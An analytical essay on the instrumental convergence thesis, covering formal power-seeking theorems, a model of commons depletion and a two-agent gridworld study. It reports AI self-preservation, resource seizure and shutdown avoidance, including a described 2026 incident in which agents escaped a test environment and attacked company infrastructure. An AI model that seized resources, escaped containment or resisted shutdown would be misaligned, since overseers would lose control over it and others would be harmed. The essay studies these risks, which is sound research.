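# Instrumental convergence in competitive games: do agents seize resources and degrade their environment to win?

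## The thesis, what competition adds, and what a game can show

An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to that. Final goals can vary widely, from winning chess games to curing cancer or making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them. If the thesis is right, an observer can predict some of what these agents will do without knowing what they ultimately want. One candidate for such a goal is staying in operation. Another is resource acquisition, which means gaining control of things usable for many ends, such as matter, energy, money, territory or computing power, beyond what the task calls for.

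The thesis began as a claim about single, very capable machines. Competition raises the questions of whether having rivals makes agents take more resources and whether it leads them to use up an environment they share. Researchers can study both questions in games, where they can set the rules, the scoring and the number of players, then count what the players take. These counts are a better test of some versions of the thesis than of others.

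### The argument for resource acquisition

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) made an early general argument for the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*. He used the word "drives" for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which included self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. The version printed the next year (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions the robot would resist being shut down, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

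Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, filled in the steps. The robot's utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, rewards only won games. Computing power helps the robot search for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot forms subgoals of getting both. Because nothing in the utility function counts against burglary, breaking into computers and robbing banks become possible ways to get them. The argument therefore depends on indifference to harm as much as on the usefulness of resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, stated both premises: more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the agent has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. If the utility function gave enough weight to harm to others, the same robot would pay for computing time instead of stealing it.

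*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee restraint.

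Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to acquire resources without limit even if it had no competitors, and his clearest case is an agent that has none. He notes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs, and that they do much of this for social reasons such as status and influence. A superintelligence with no social competitors would lack those reasons, but with mature technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and perimeter defences. Getting more would also become much easier once it could build probes that copy themselves. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check and recheck that it had made 32, as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected utility.

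*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the exact condition under which having more policies to choose from is never worse for an agent. If the agent can still use all its old policies, at their old values and without giving anything up, the best expected value it can attain is at least as high as before. Acquiring resources in practice can break this condition, because it takes time, alters the environment and may provoke responses that reduce the value of what the agent gained. Such responses hardly matter for an agent alone on a planet, but they may be the largest of these effects for an agent with rivals. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats the convergent value of resources and energy as a conjecture, which seems right.

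The phrase "a wide range of final goals" also needs a definition. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines drawing an agent's final goals at random, with no partiality between outcomes, and calls a goal convergent if the agent is more likely than not to pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent in this sense. He also proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis yields no prediction unless we know what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Evenly matched rivals prevent each other from gaining such power, so Tarsney's analysis suggests that the thesis will predict less in a balanced contest. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. When final desires are drawn at random, he finds biases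 towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires, among others, but by Tarsney's account he does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

### Would help, will pursue, will pursue at any price

Bostrom's wording contains an inference, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes it apart. He distinguishes three claims of rising strength:

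- **Goal Realization:** several values would raise the chances of achieving an agent's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money illustrates the gaps. It would help with most of what Thorstad wants, and he hopes for his monthly pay. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control of the world, which Thorstad thinks is partly because most would find the prospect unappealing. Getting from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit requires showing that nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the gain. Getting to the catastrophic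 version requires showing that this holds even when the pursuit would do far more harm to the other things it cares about. Thorstad also doubts that the formal theorems on power-seeking close the gap. He concludes that the leading arguments do not prove the strongest claim, though he does not claim to have refuted it.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is thin. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model that he concedes was far from the best, and it declined with sensible moral reasons. A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it acts as an agent with a task and tools. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken out of a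 test environment and attacked the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, said afterwards that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, in part because it might be generally useful to them. This is a plain example of Goal Pursuit, though the agents were cooperating with one another, and it does not change the case for the catastrophic version.

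Applied to a resource in a game, such as land, the three claims are that more land would help most players win, that most players try to get more land, and that players strip the land until nobody can live on it. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next.

### Taking more and ruining what is shared

Agents compete when what one takes or achieves reduces what another can take or achieve. Environment degradation is a lasting decline in a stock or condition that several agents depend on, caused by their own actions. Rivals may make agents take more, and they may also make agents ruin what they share. These are separate claims that need different arguments and evidence, though people who worry about competition tend to conflate them.

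Omohundro argues that an agent prefers to acquire resources sooner, partly because it can use them for longer and partly because a first mover can keep rivals from using them. The agent also has reason to go after what others already hold, through trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) turns this last point into an economic model. An AI that aims to make paperclips starts with no special means of seizing resources or protecting its own. It can invest some of its resources in ways of taking resources from others, from cleverer trading to violence, and once it reaches a given level of power it can take everything held by agents below that level. The danger in the model is that an agent diverts enough resources from paperclips to become the most powerful agent.

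Competition can also give an agent reasons not to seize resources, and Bostrom supplied one of them himself. He wrote that agents competing with others of similar power may often find that investing in more material resources is not worthwhile. If competitors have already secured what is within reach, a late starter may have nothing left to colonize. He added that strategic considerations among powerful agents were not well understood and might importantly qualify his examples. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, noted that when victory is uncertain, an agent's choice depends on its expected utility from cooperating relative to its expected utility from conflict. A lower chance of winning makes aggression less attractive. Theory therefore does not settle whether competition makes an agent more or less likely to seize resources. A rival gives the agent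 a reason to grab resources first and a reason to avoid a fight, and which reason is stronger depends on the odds of winning and the value of peace.

Agents can seize resources without degrading their environment. An army that captures a province gains a resource, but the land may be as fertile as before. Degradation requires a stock that agents can exhaust or a condition that their activity worsens, and it can happen without competition. Thorstad mentions an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues in which an agent with no competitors learned to chop trees as fast as it could where trees were plentiful. It kept doing this in a new environment where trees were scarce, and deforested the area.

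The best-known argument that many users will ruin a shared resource is the tragedy of the commons, from a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin. A herdsman on an open pasture gains the whole value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes. Because every herdsman reasons this way, the herds grow until the pasture fails, although nobody wanted that outcome or cared about beating his neighbours. Hardin's solutions were private property or coercion that the users agree to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied, above all in *Governing the Commons* (1990), with cases such as Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, where users had kept a shared resource going for centuries by making their own rules, monitoring one another and penalizing breaches. Real users often have these means, which Hardin's herdsmen lack. The political scientist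 Princen, in *Ss and Ds*, builds a model on premises that allow for both outcomes: people tend to set up regimes that restrict access, they tend not to "foul their own nests", and they deplete other people's resources with little regard for the long run. If those premises are right, users protect a resource because they expect to still have it later.

"Competition" is used loosely for three different conditions. Scarcity means that there is not enough for everything an agent wants to do, and even a hermit can face it. Rivalry over a common-pool resource means that anyone can draw on a stock and each withdrawal leaves less for the others. The herdsmen in Hardin's story are rivals in this sense even if they wish each other well. Playing to win means that an agent cares about its relative payoff, which is its own gain minus its rival's. Such an agent will accept a loss if its rival loses more,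 which Hardin's herdsmen have no reason to do.

### A unit of harvest, taken or left

An invented example, with no data behind it, shows how these conditions act on a decision. Let one unit of a renewable stock, say fish or timber, be worth 1 to an agent that harvests it now. If the agent leaves it, the unit grows to 1+g by the next turn. The agent expects to get a share s of the grown unit, and others get the rest. It also prefers rewards sooner: for each turn of delay it multiplies a reward by a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1. Leaving the unit is then worth s·d·(1+g), and an agent that cares about its own harvest leaves it if

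s·d·(1+g) > 1.

Now suppose that the agent is one of two rivals and cares about relative payoff. Harvesting at once puts it ahead by 1. If it waits, it gets s(1+g) and the rival gets (1−s)(1+g), which makes a lead of (2s−1)(1+g) one turn later. The agent leaves the unit only if

(2s−1)·d·(1+g) > 1.

With growth of 25 per cent a turn (g = 0.25) and d = 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Expected share s | Leaving is worth, for own harvest | Leaving is worth, for relative payoff | Decision |
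|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | Both agents leave the unit |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.95 | The agent that cares about its own harvest leaves it; the one that plays to win takes it |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | Both agents take it |

The agent that cares only about its own harvest stops leaving the unit to grow once its expected share falls below about 0.84. The agent that plays to win stops at about 0.92. Its threshold is midway between the first agent's threshold and 1 for any growth rate at which a sole owner would wait. The wish to win is responsible for the lost growth only when the expected share is between 0.84 and 0.92, because below 0.84 both agents take the unit. In this example, most of the pressure on the stock comes from insecure access, and the competitive motive adds a fairly narrow range of shares at which the agent won't wait.

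At an even split, the agent that cares about its own harvest would leave the unit if it grew by more than about 111 per cent a turn, but the agent that plays to win would take it at any growth rate. Half of the growth would go to its rival, so waiting would gain it no lead. Playing to win therefore does the most damage beyond what rivalry alone would cause when the commons is very productive.

The same formula applies when an agent has no rivals. With s = 1 and g = 0.25, an owner leaves the unit only if d is above 0.8. A less patient owner harvests everything, and so does a hungry one that cannot otherwise survive until the next turn, which is one way scarcity can cause depletion without competition. Acquisition and degradation do not always go together under this formula. An agent that fences off the stock or drives its rival away raises its own s towards 1, so it has a reason to let the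 stock grow and may conserve the resource it seized.

The example treats s as a fixed number, but a rival may respond to restraint with restraint, or to a raid with a raid, so today's harvest can change tomorrow's share. It also leaves out that an early unit may be used to get weapons or tools that yield more units, which raises the value of taking it now. And because it covers only one turn, it leaves out the risk that the whole stock collapses, which might restrain even a player that wants only to win.

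### What a game can test

An incentive is what would serve an agent's goal, and a propensity is what the agent actually does. The difference parallels Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. A researcher finds an incentive by solving the game for the policy that scores best under its rules, and a propensity by running agents and observing them. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward, falls somewhere between these methods because it pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward. When training works, the agent's behaviour is a fair guide to the incentives. When it fails, the agent may deplete a stock even though preserving it would have earned more reward, as the tree-harvester may have done. A depleted stock at the end of a run could therefore result from either the incentives or failed training, and only a comparison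 with the best available policy can show which.

A game's rules can also produce the result. If the score is the amount harvested, then harvesting is the agent's final goal, and a large harvest is not evidence that agents with different final goals would converge on harvesting. Such a game can still test degradation, since it can show whether agents will destroy the source of their own score. A test of convergence would give agents several different final goals, none of which is the resource, and check whether they gather it anyway. The last turn also affects the result, because growth after it is worth nothing to any player. In the example, d drops to zero and everyone harvests whatever remains. A researcher who looked only at the final stock would record ruin even if the players had been careful until the last move. If the rules let players harvest and attack but not talk, monitor or punish,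 they put the players in the position of Hardin's herdsmen, so the players' failure is not evidence against Ostrom.

When agents are told to win, the competitive motive comes from the instruction, which makes relative payoff their final goal. In the example, where the expected share is 0.9, that instruction implies taking the unit. Such an experiment can show how far agents will go when ordered to compete, which is useful because people do give such orders, but it can't show that agents come to compete unprompted. To test that, researchers need to give the agents goals of their own, leave out any mention of rivals or rankings, and add a second condition in which the same agents play without rivals. Language models are harder to test because they learn from human text, which probably included the tragedy of the commons many times. A model that spares the fish may have recognized the story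 and be repeating its moral.

The catastrophic version of the thesis is the hardest to test in a game, and the results can err in either direction. Thorstad would not rob the bank because he cares about things besides money, but a game with a single score leaves those things out. An agent that ruins a simulated forest for points loses nothing that its score counts, so its behavior may overstate what an agent with wider concerns would do. A game may also understate the danger because it fixes the moves in advance, while a capable agent outside a game can look for moves that nobody listed.

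## When power-seeking is provably optimal, and what the proofs leave out

A proof can show what a perfect player would do in a given world, even if nobody could build or train one. Two mathematical models support the instrumental convergence thesis with such proofs. In one, an agent takes resources from places it does not care about, which is the closest either model comes to environmental degradation. In the other, an agent with an arbitrary goal usually does best by keeping its options open. Both models describe the incentives of a single agent in a world with no other optimiser.

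### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent allocates resources from its pool to the regions and takes an action in each one. Resources are anything that makes actions possible, including technology, and allocating more of them to a region may allow more actions there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up the allocated resources, return them or produce new ones. Any returned or new resources go into the pool for the next step, and regions affect one another only through this pool. Each region's final state receives a score, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total.

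The agent is indifferent to a region if the state the region ends up in doesn't affect the agent's score. It then has only instrumental reasons to act there. The model's key notion is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that gives back the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back.

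The first theorem concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. If the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, the agent can take the lunch and still get the highest possible score. At least one optimal strategy therefore extracts something from the region, though others may not. The second theorem shows that every optimal strategy does so if the extra resources make possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do elsewhere without them. The third extends this result to an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state could make to the agent's score.

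For instance, suppose the agent's best plan elsewhere scores 10 without a forest's timber and 14 with it. If the state of the forest can change the agent's score by at most 3, every optimal strategy cuts some timber, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If it could change the score by 5, the theorem doesn't establish whether an optimal strategy must cut any.

A guarantee that the agent extracts something is weak, since a forester who fells one tree a year and lets the rest grow would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares need further assumptions to get an agent that strips a region nearly bare, and they supply them in a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip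 a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If region h has zero weight, and the other regions have positive weights and start with at least m 0s between them, then every optimal strategy burns all the usable cells in region h, or all but one.

The proof shows that any strategy that leaves two cells unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains somewhere the agent cares about, the agent could burn one of the two cells and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains there, region h cannot have supplied enough energy for all the flips, so the agent must have burned a cell in a region it values. It could have kept that cell and burned the two unburned cells instead, using one to replace the lost energy and the other to set the kept cell to 1.

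This result depends on the rule that a burned cell never recovers. If the cells in region h grew back, the agent could harvest them no faster than they regrew and still eventually set every cell it valued to 1, because it does not discount the future. It would then reach the highest possible score without stripping the region, and the proof would fail. The Bit Universe is therefore a better model of nonrenewable resources, such as ore, than of renewable ones, such as pasture.

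An agent that cares about a region does not preserve it either. If the agent puts positive weight on region h, it leaves at most one 0 there, since it can always burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. With a larger weight, it sets more cells to 1 and burns fewer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine people living in region h, who would probably want a different pattern from the one the agent produces.

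Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds much of this unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for a place will treat it badly. He also points out that the weights are set outside the model. Designers could give the human region a large weight, which would draw resources into it, and they could make the agent averse to risk or give it rules against catastrophic trades. The best reply comes from the Bit Universe, where a large weight protects the residents only if they and the agent agree on what makes a region good. This answers the point about weights but not the one about rules, because the model assumes an agent that has none.

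Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to argue against the idea that a powerful agent would leave people alone because space holds far more energy than the Earth. The agent can use both, so it would take the Earth's resources if doing so yielded more than it used up. They cite estimates of roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day per square metre of land, and about 100 million joules stored in biomass. Likewise, the agent trades as long as trade yields more than force. They accept that trade may well be easier for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. For rivals of similar strength, then, the model can produce either peaceful exchange or plunder, depending on the resources the modeller assumes each would use up.

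### POWER and the meaning of "most"

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from goals instead of resources. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and it is optimal if it earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

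They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − d)/d) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for state s, V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and d is the discount factor. The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − d)/d converts the rest to a reward per step. Without it, the total would tend to grow without limit as d approached 1.

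For example, suppose an agent can go left to a single state A, where it stays forever, or right to a room with two states, B and C, where it can settle in either. The rewards of the three states are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At A the agent can only get A's reward, which averages 1/2, so POWER there is 1/2. In the room it can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3.

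If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the probability that going right is the better choice is also 2/3, because each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of them are in the room. With n states in the room, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine states. It is the same for every continuous distribution of rewards, whereas POWER depends on the distribution. If all the rewards doubled, POWER in the room would rise to 4/3 and the probability would still be 2/3.

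The theorems also cover goals that are not random. For example, a reward function might pay 3 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C, so that going left is best. These numbers can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The 3 lands on A in two of them and in the room in the other four, so going right is best for four of the six permutations. Turner and colleagues call the full set of permutations an orbit. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by relabelling the states.

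"Most" refers to a comparison within orbits. Going right tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour going right as favour going left. Ties are enough for this basic claim, although a further condition rules out the reverse claim when going right offers something that going left cannot match. Every permutation counts equally, however odd the goal it describes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others.

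The conclusion also requires a symmetry in which the agent's options after going right contain a copy of its options after going left. Swapping pairs of state labels must turn every possible future on the left into one on the right. Exact copies are hard to find. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states or cycles in which it can settle matter. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to avoid ending up in any one inescapable state, such as shutdown, if they could settle elsewhere. In a version of Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards instead of the usual score, optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death, since a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Where neither set of options contains a copy of the other, these theorems do not rank them. Tarsney similarly found that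 an agent's choices cannot all be ranked by power without information about its goals.

The same reasoning can favour restraint towards the environment. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase would only remove options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. A standing forest is similar, since an agent can clear it later but cannot quickly restore it. Burning a cell in the Bit Universe also removes options in region h, but the energy opens up others elsewhere. An agent that wants to keep its options open will therefore destroy something if using it as fuel gives the agent more options than leaving it intact, and spare it otherwise.

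### From keeping options open to taking resources from others

Turner and colleagues' proofs concern an agent's options. They explicitly conjecture that agents would also take resources from others, and expect that when d is close to 1, optimal policies will accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. They add that they do not formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. A proof would have to show that resources enlarge the agent's options in the exact sense the theorems require, after accounting for what the agent gives up to get them, and that the gain persists however the other agents respond.

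Even without other agents, more POWER is not always worth pursuing. Turner and colleagues construct a counterexample in which one path leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The path to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals.

A hypothetical example shows how the risk of losing a conflict affects POWER. An agent holds a territory with k states where it could settle, and rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If it stays at peace, its POWER is k/(k + 1). If it attacks a neighbour, it gains one state if it wins but keeps only one state if it loses, which happens with probability q. Attacking raises its expected POWER only if q is below 2/(k(k + 1)).

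| States held | POWER at peace | POWER after victory | Attacking raises expected POWER if the chance of defeat is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 2.2% |

An agent with a single option has nothing to lose by attacking. One that already has nine will attack only if it is almost certain to win, because each extra option adds less than the one before. These thresholds depend on rewards being uniformly distributed. If a few rare states had very large rewards, an extra state would be worth more and the agent would accept worse odds. If victory were certain, attacking would raise POWER however many options the agent already had. So an agent that seeks POWER may attack opponents who can't defend themselves but leave its equals alone, even though its goals are the same in both cases.

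Thorstad objects that these theorems don't support the claim that the argument for catastrophe needs. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals may be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. An agent could also want to avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anybody. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, because it could have fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about the degree of power-seeking, using nation-states as an example. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

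The best reply relies on scarcity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents with misspecified goals would compete with people because "there are only so many resources to go around". An agent that needs the same land as its neighbour has a reason to take it, even if it has nothing against the neighbour. This is a good reason to expect conflict when resources are scarce and the agent can always use more of them. But the theorems on options do not assume scarcity, and an agent with a modest goal might never run short.

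### What a count of goals can predict

Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering. Designers could then make agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another and would not be tempted to enter. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument that they will avoid shutdown.

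A defender can agree that near-identical states should not count separately, and instead count goals by the features of the world they concern. An agent that cares about factories or forests would find little of interest in Dreamland and much more outside it. This preserves the claim about shutdown, but the result depends on which features the defender counts. Applying the theorem to a game raises the same problem, because a map with ten indistinguishable fields could count as having ten places to settle or only one.

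In my reading, Thorstad's most serious objection is that permuting an agent's goals may produce goals the agent could not easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers describes a possible person, but it was not mere luck that he did not become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of permutations that favor crime without making him much more likely to commit one. Training also makes some goals far more likely than others.

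Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. Turner later extended the theory to decision procedures whose goals people can change by adjusting parameters, as they often can with useful training processes. He proves that a wide range of these procedures tend to seek power, and that the share of parameter settings that lead to it grows with the power at stake. If he is right, designers who want to avoid power-seeking have to aim for the less common settings. The proofs do not show how often they would miss, which depends on training.

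Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. In his model, the agent can have a desire of any strength for each complete way the world could go, including how it gets there. The strengths of these desires are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either.

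Biases can appear once there are three or more acts. Gallow counts an act as favoured if the agent's chance of choosing it from n acts is above 1/n, so even a small excess is enough. In one of his illustrations, the chances for three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, and the most likely choice is the act that leaves least to chance. In any three-way choice of this kind, each act has at least a 25 per cent chance, so random desires never exclude any of them. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard resources.

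When the agent plans several moves ahead, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In the fork, the agent has three complete plans: go left, go right and settle in B, or go right and settle in C. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent goes right with probability 2/3, as before. But extra choices can also make the future less predictable, and the bias towards leaving less to chance then favours acts that allow fewer choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision at issue.

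The assumption most open to challenge is that desires for different worlds are independent. Real goals tend to assign similar value to similar worlds, so an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If many goals are about having more of something, resources help with all of them, and Gallow's even odds no longer follow. He has answered such objections by asking which distribution he should use instead. That is a fair question, because the result depends heavily on the distribution. A bias can also be almost as strong as a guarantee. With 99 states in the room, the agent at the fork goes right 99 per cent of the time.

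In most games the designer supplies the reward, so nobody has to guess it from a distribution. Counting how many goals make power-seeking optimal is more useful when the goal is unknown.

### One optimiser and no rivals

Neither model contains a second agent with its own goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict what will happen in the regions they occupy, and leave competition between similarly powerful agents to future work. In a Markov decision process, a rival with a fixed strategy can be part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. A rival that learns is harder to include, because the same action in the same state would have different results as the rival changed its strategy. Other researchers have since measured POWER with two agents in a maze.

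The proofs leave out rivals, which matters a great deal for depletion. An agent alone in a forest keeps the option of using the trees if it leaves them standing. With a rival in the forest, the trees may be gone by the next turn, so the argument for leaving the vase intact no longer applies to the trees. The proofs also leave out relative payoff. Turner and colleagues consider arbitrary rewards for states of the world, and few of these would equal the agent's own stock minus its rival's. Unless the reward has that form, the agent gains nothing from a rival's loss in itself.

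Trained agents may also fall well short of optimal play. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. In their extreme example, going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). A perfect player has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so it has more options on the left. Similarly, if a harvesting agent has never left a stock alone long enough to see it regrow, stripping the stock may be the best policy it knows. It could also leave a stock untouched because it never learned how to harvest it.

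## Two agents in a maze: does rivalry arise without conflicting goals?

The proofs about power-seeking cover one agent with no rivals. The series *Experiments in instrumental convergence* is about whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. In one of its studies, *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) put a second agent into the same world and calculated how much each situation was worth to each agent. They found that agents with statistically unrelated final goals tended to value opposite situations, though part of that opposition comes from the way they sampled the goals.

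### A slow learner and a fast one

The agents move in a gridworld, a board of cells on which an agent can stay put or move one step at a time. The main gridworld is a maze of 31 cells with junctions, corridors and dead ends. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. A state consists of both agents' positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states when the agents can share a cell.

Agent H learns first. The researchers draw a reward function at random and find the best policy for it while A moves at random, as if A were part of nature. They then freeze H's policy, draw a separate reward function for A, and find A's best response. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. They use this order because they assume a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison.

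POWER, the average over many goals of how well an agent can do from a given state, now depends on what the other agent does. A's POWER is based on the reward it can get with its best response to H. H's POWER is based on the reward its frozen policy gets once A stops moving at random and starts pursuing its own goal.

Harris and Suo then compare two correlations. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how far their final goals agree. The correlation between their POWER values across all states is negative if states that are good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's. Identical rewards give a POWER correlation of 1. With independent rewards (correlation 0), the POWER correlations in the maze were as follows.

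| | Short-sighted agents (d = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (d = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

They call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". On a smaller grid of nine cells, the figure was about −0.5, and it rose to zero only when they set the correlation between the two agents' rewards to about 0.2.

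These correlations show how consistently the agents' prospects diverge, but not how large the effect is. In one comparison, H's position stays the same while A is either in a corridor or at a junction, where A has more options. H's POWER is 0.680 when A is in the corridor and 0.653 when A is at the junction, a difference of about 4 per cent.

### Goals that depend on where the other agent stands

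The correlations are negative even when the agents can share a cell, which is odd because they can then walk through each other. The explanation is in a footnote. Harris and Suo drew a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards for the cells around it. The two goals are statistically unrelated, but each depends on where the other agent is.

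Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and that the agents could share cells. Neither would then affect the other, so each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation between H's POWER and A's across all 961 states would be zero. The negative figures in the first row of the table therefore depend entirely on how the researchers sampled the rewards.

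A simple calculation suggests why H does worse in that row when A has more options. Suppose H chooses between two cells, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If A cannot move, H knows both rewards and picks the larger, which averages 0.67. If A is equally likely to end up in either of two places, each of H's choices is worth the average of two random rewards, and the better choice averages 0.62. H loses value because it can't tell where A will go. A can predict H, since H's policy is fixed and A has learned its best response to it. This fits the finding that A's POWER hardly depended on H's position when the agents could share a cell.

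"Competition" is a strong word for this, because A takes nothing from H and is almost indifferent to where H is. H cannot act against A, since its policy was fixed before A began to learn. H's low POWER shows that it is vulnerable to an agent with other aims. The case for rivalry is stronger when the agents can block each other.

### One good cell and two agents who want it

An invented maze shows how two agents can want the same cell even if each cares only about its own position. The maze has a centre cell and four arms of one cell each, and the agents cannot share a cell. Each agent has a favourite cell, drawn independently, with all five cells equally likely. It earns 1 for every step it spends there and nothing elsewhere. With a discount factor of d, an agent that needs k steps to reach its favourite cell earns d^k times what it would have earned by starting there.

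All four arms are one step from the centre, so starting in the centre is worth (1 + 4d)/5, averaged over the possible favourites. From an arm, the centre is one step away and the other three arms are two steps away, so starting in an arm is worth (1 + d + 3d²)/5 if the way is clear. The centre is worth more for any d between 0 and 1. An agent that did not yet know its favourite cell would choose to start in the centre, and so would its rival, but only one of them can start there.

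The rival's favourite cell is the centre one time in five. The rival then goes there and stays, so an agent in an arm can never leave. That agent earns something only if its own arm is its favourite, so its position is worth 1/5.

| Discount factor d | Centre | Arm, with the way clear | Arm, with a rival settled in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
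| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

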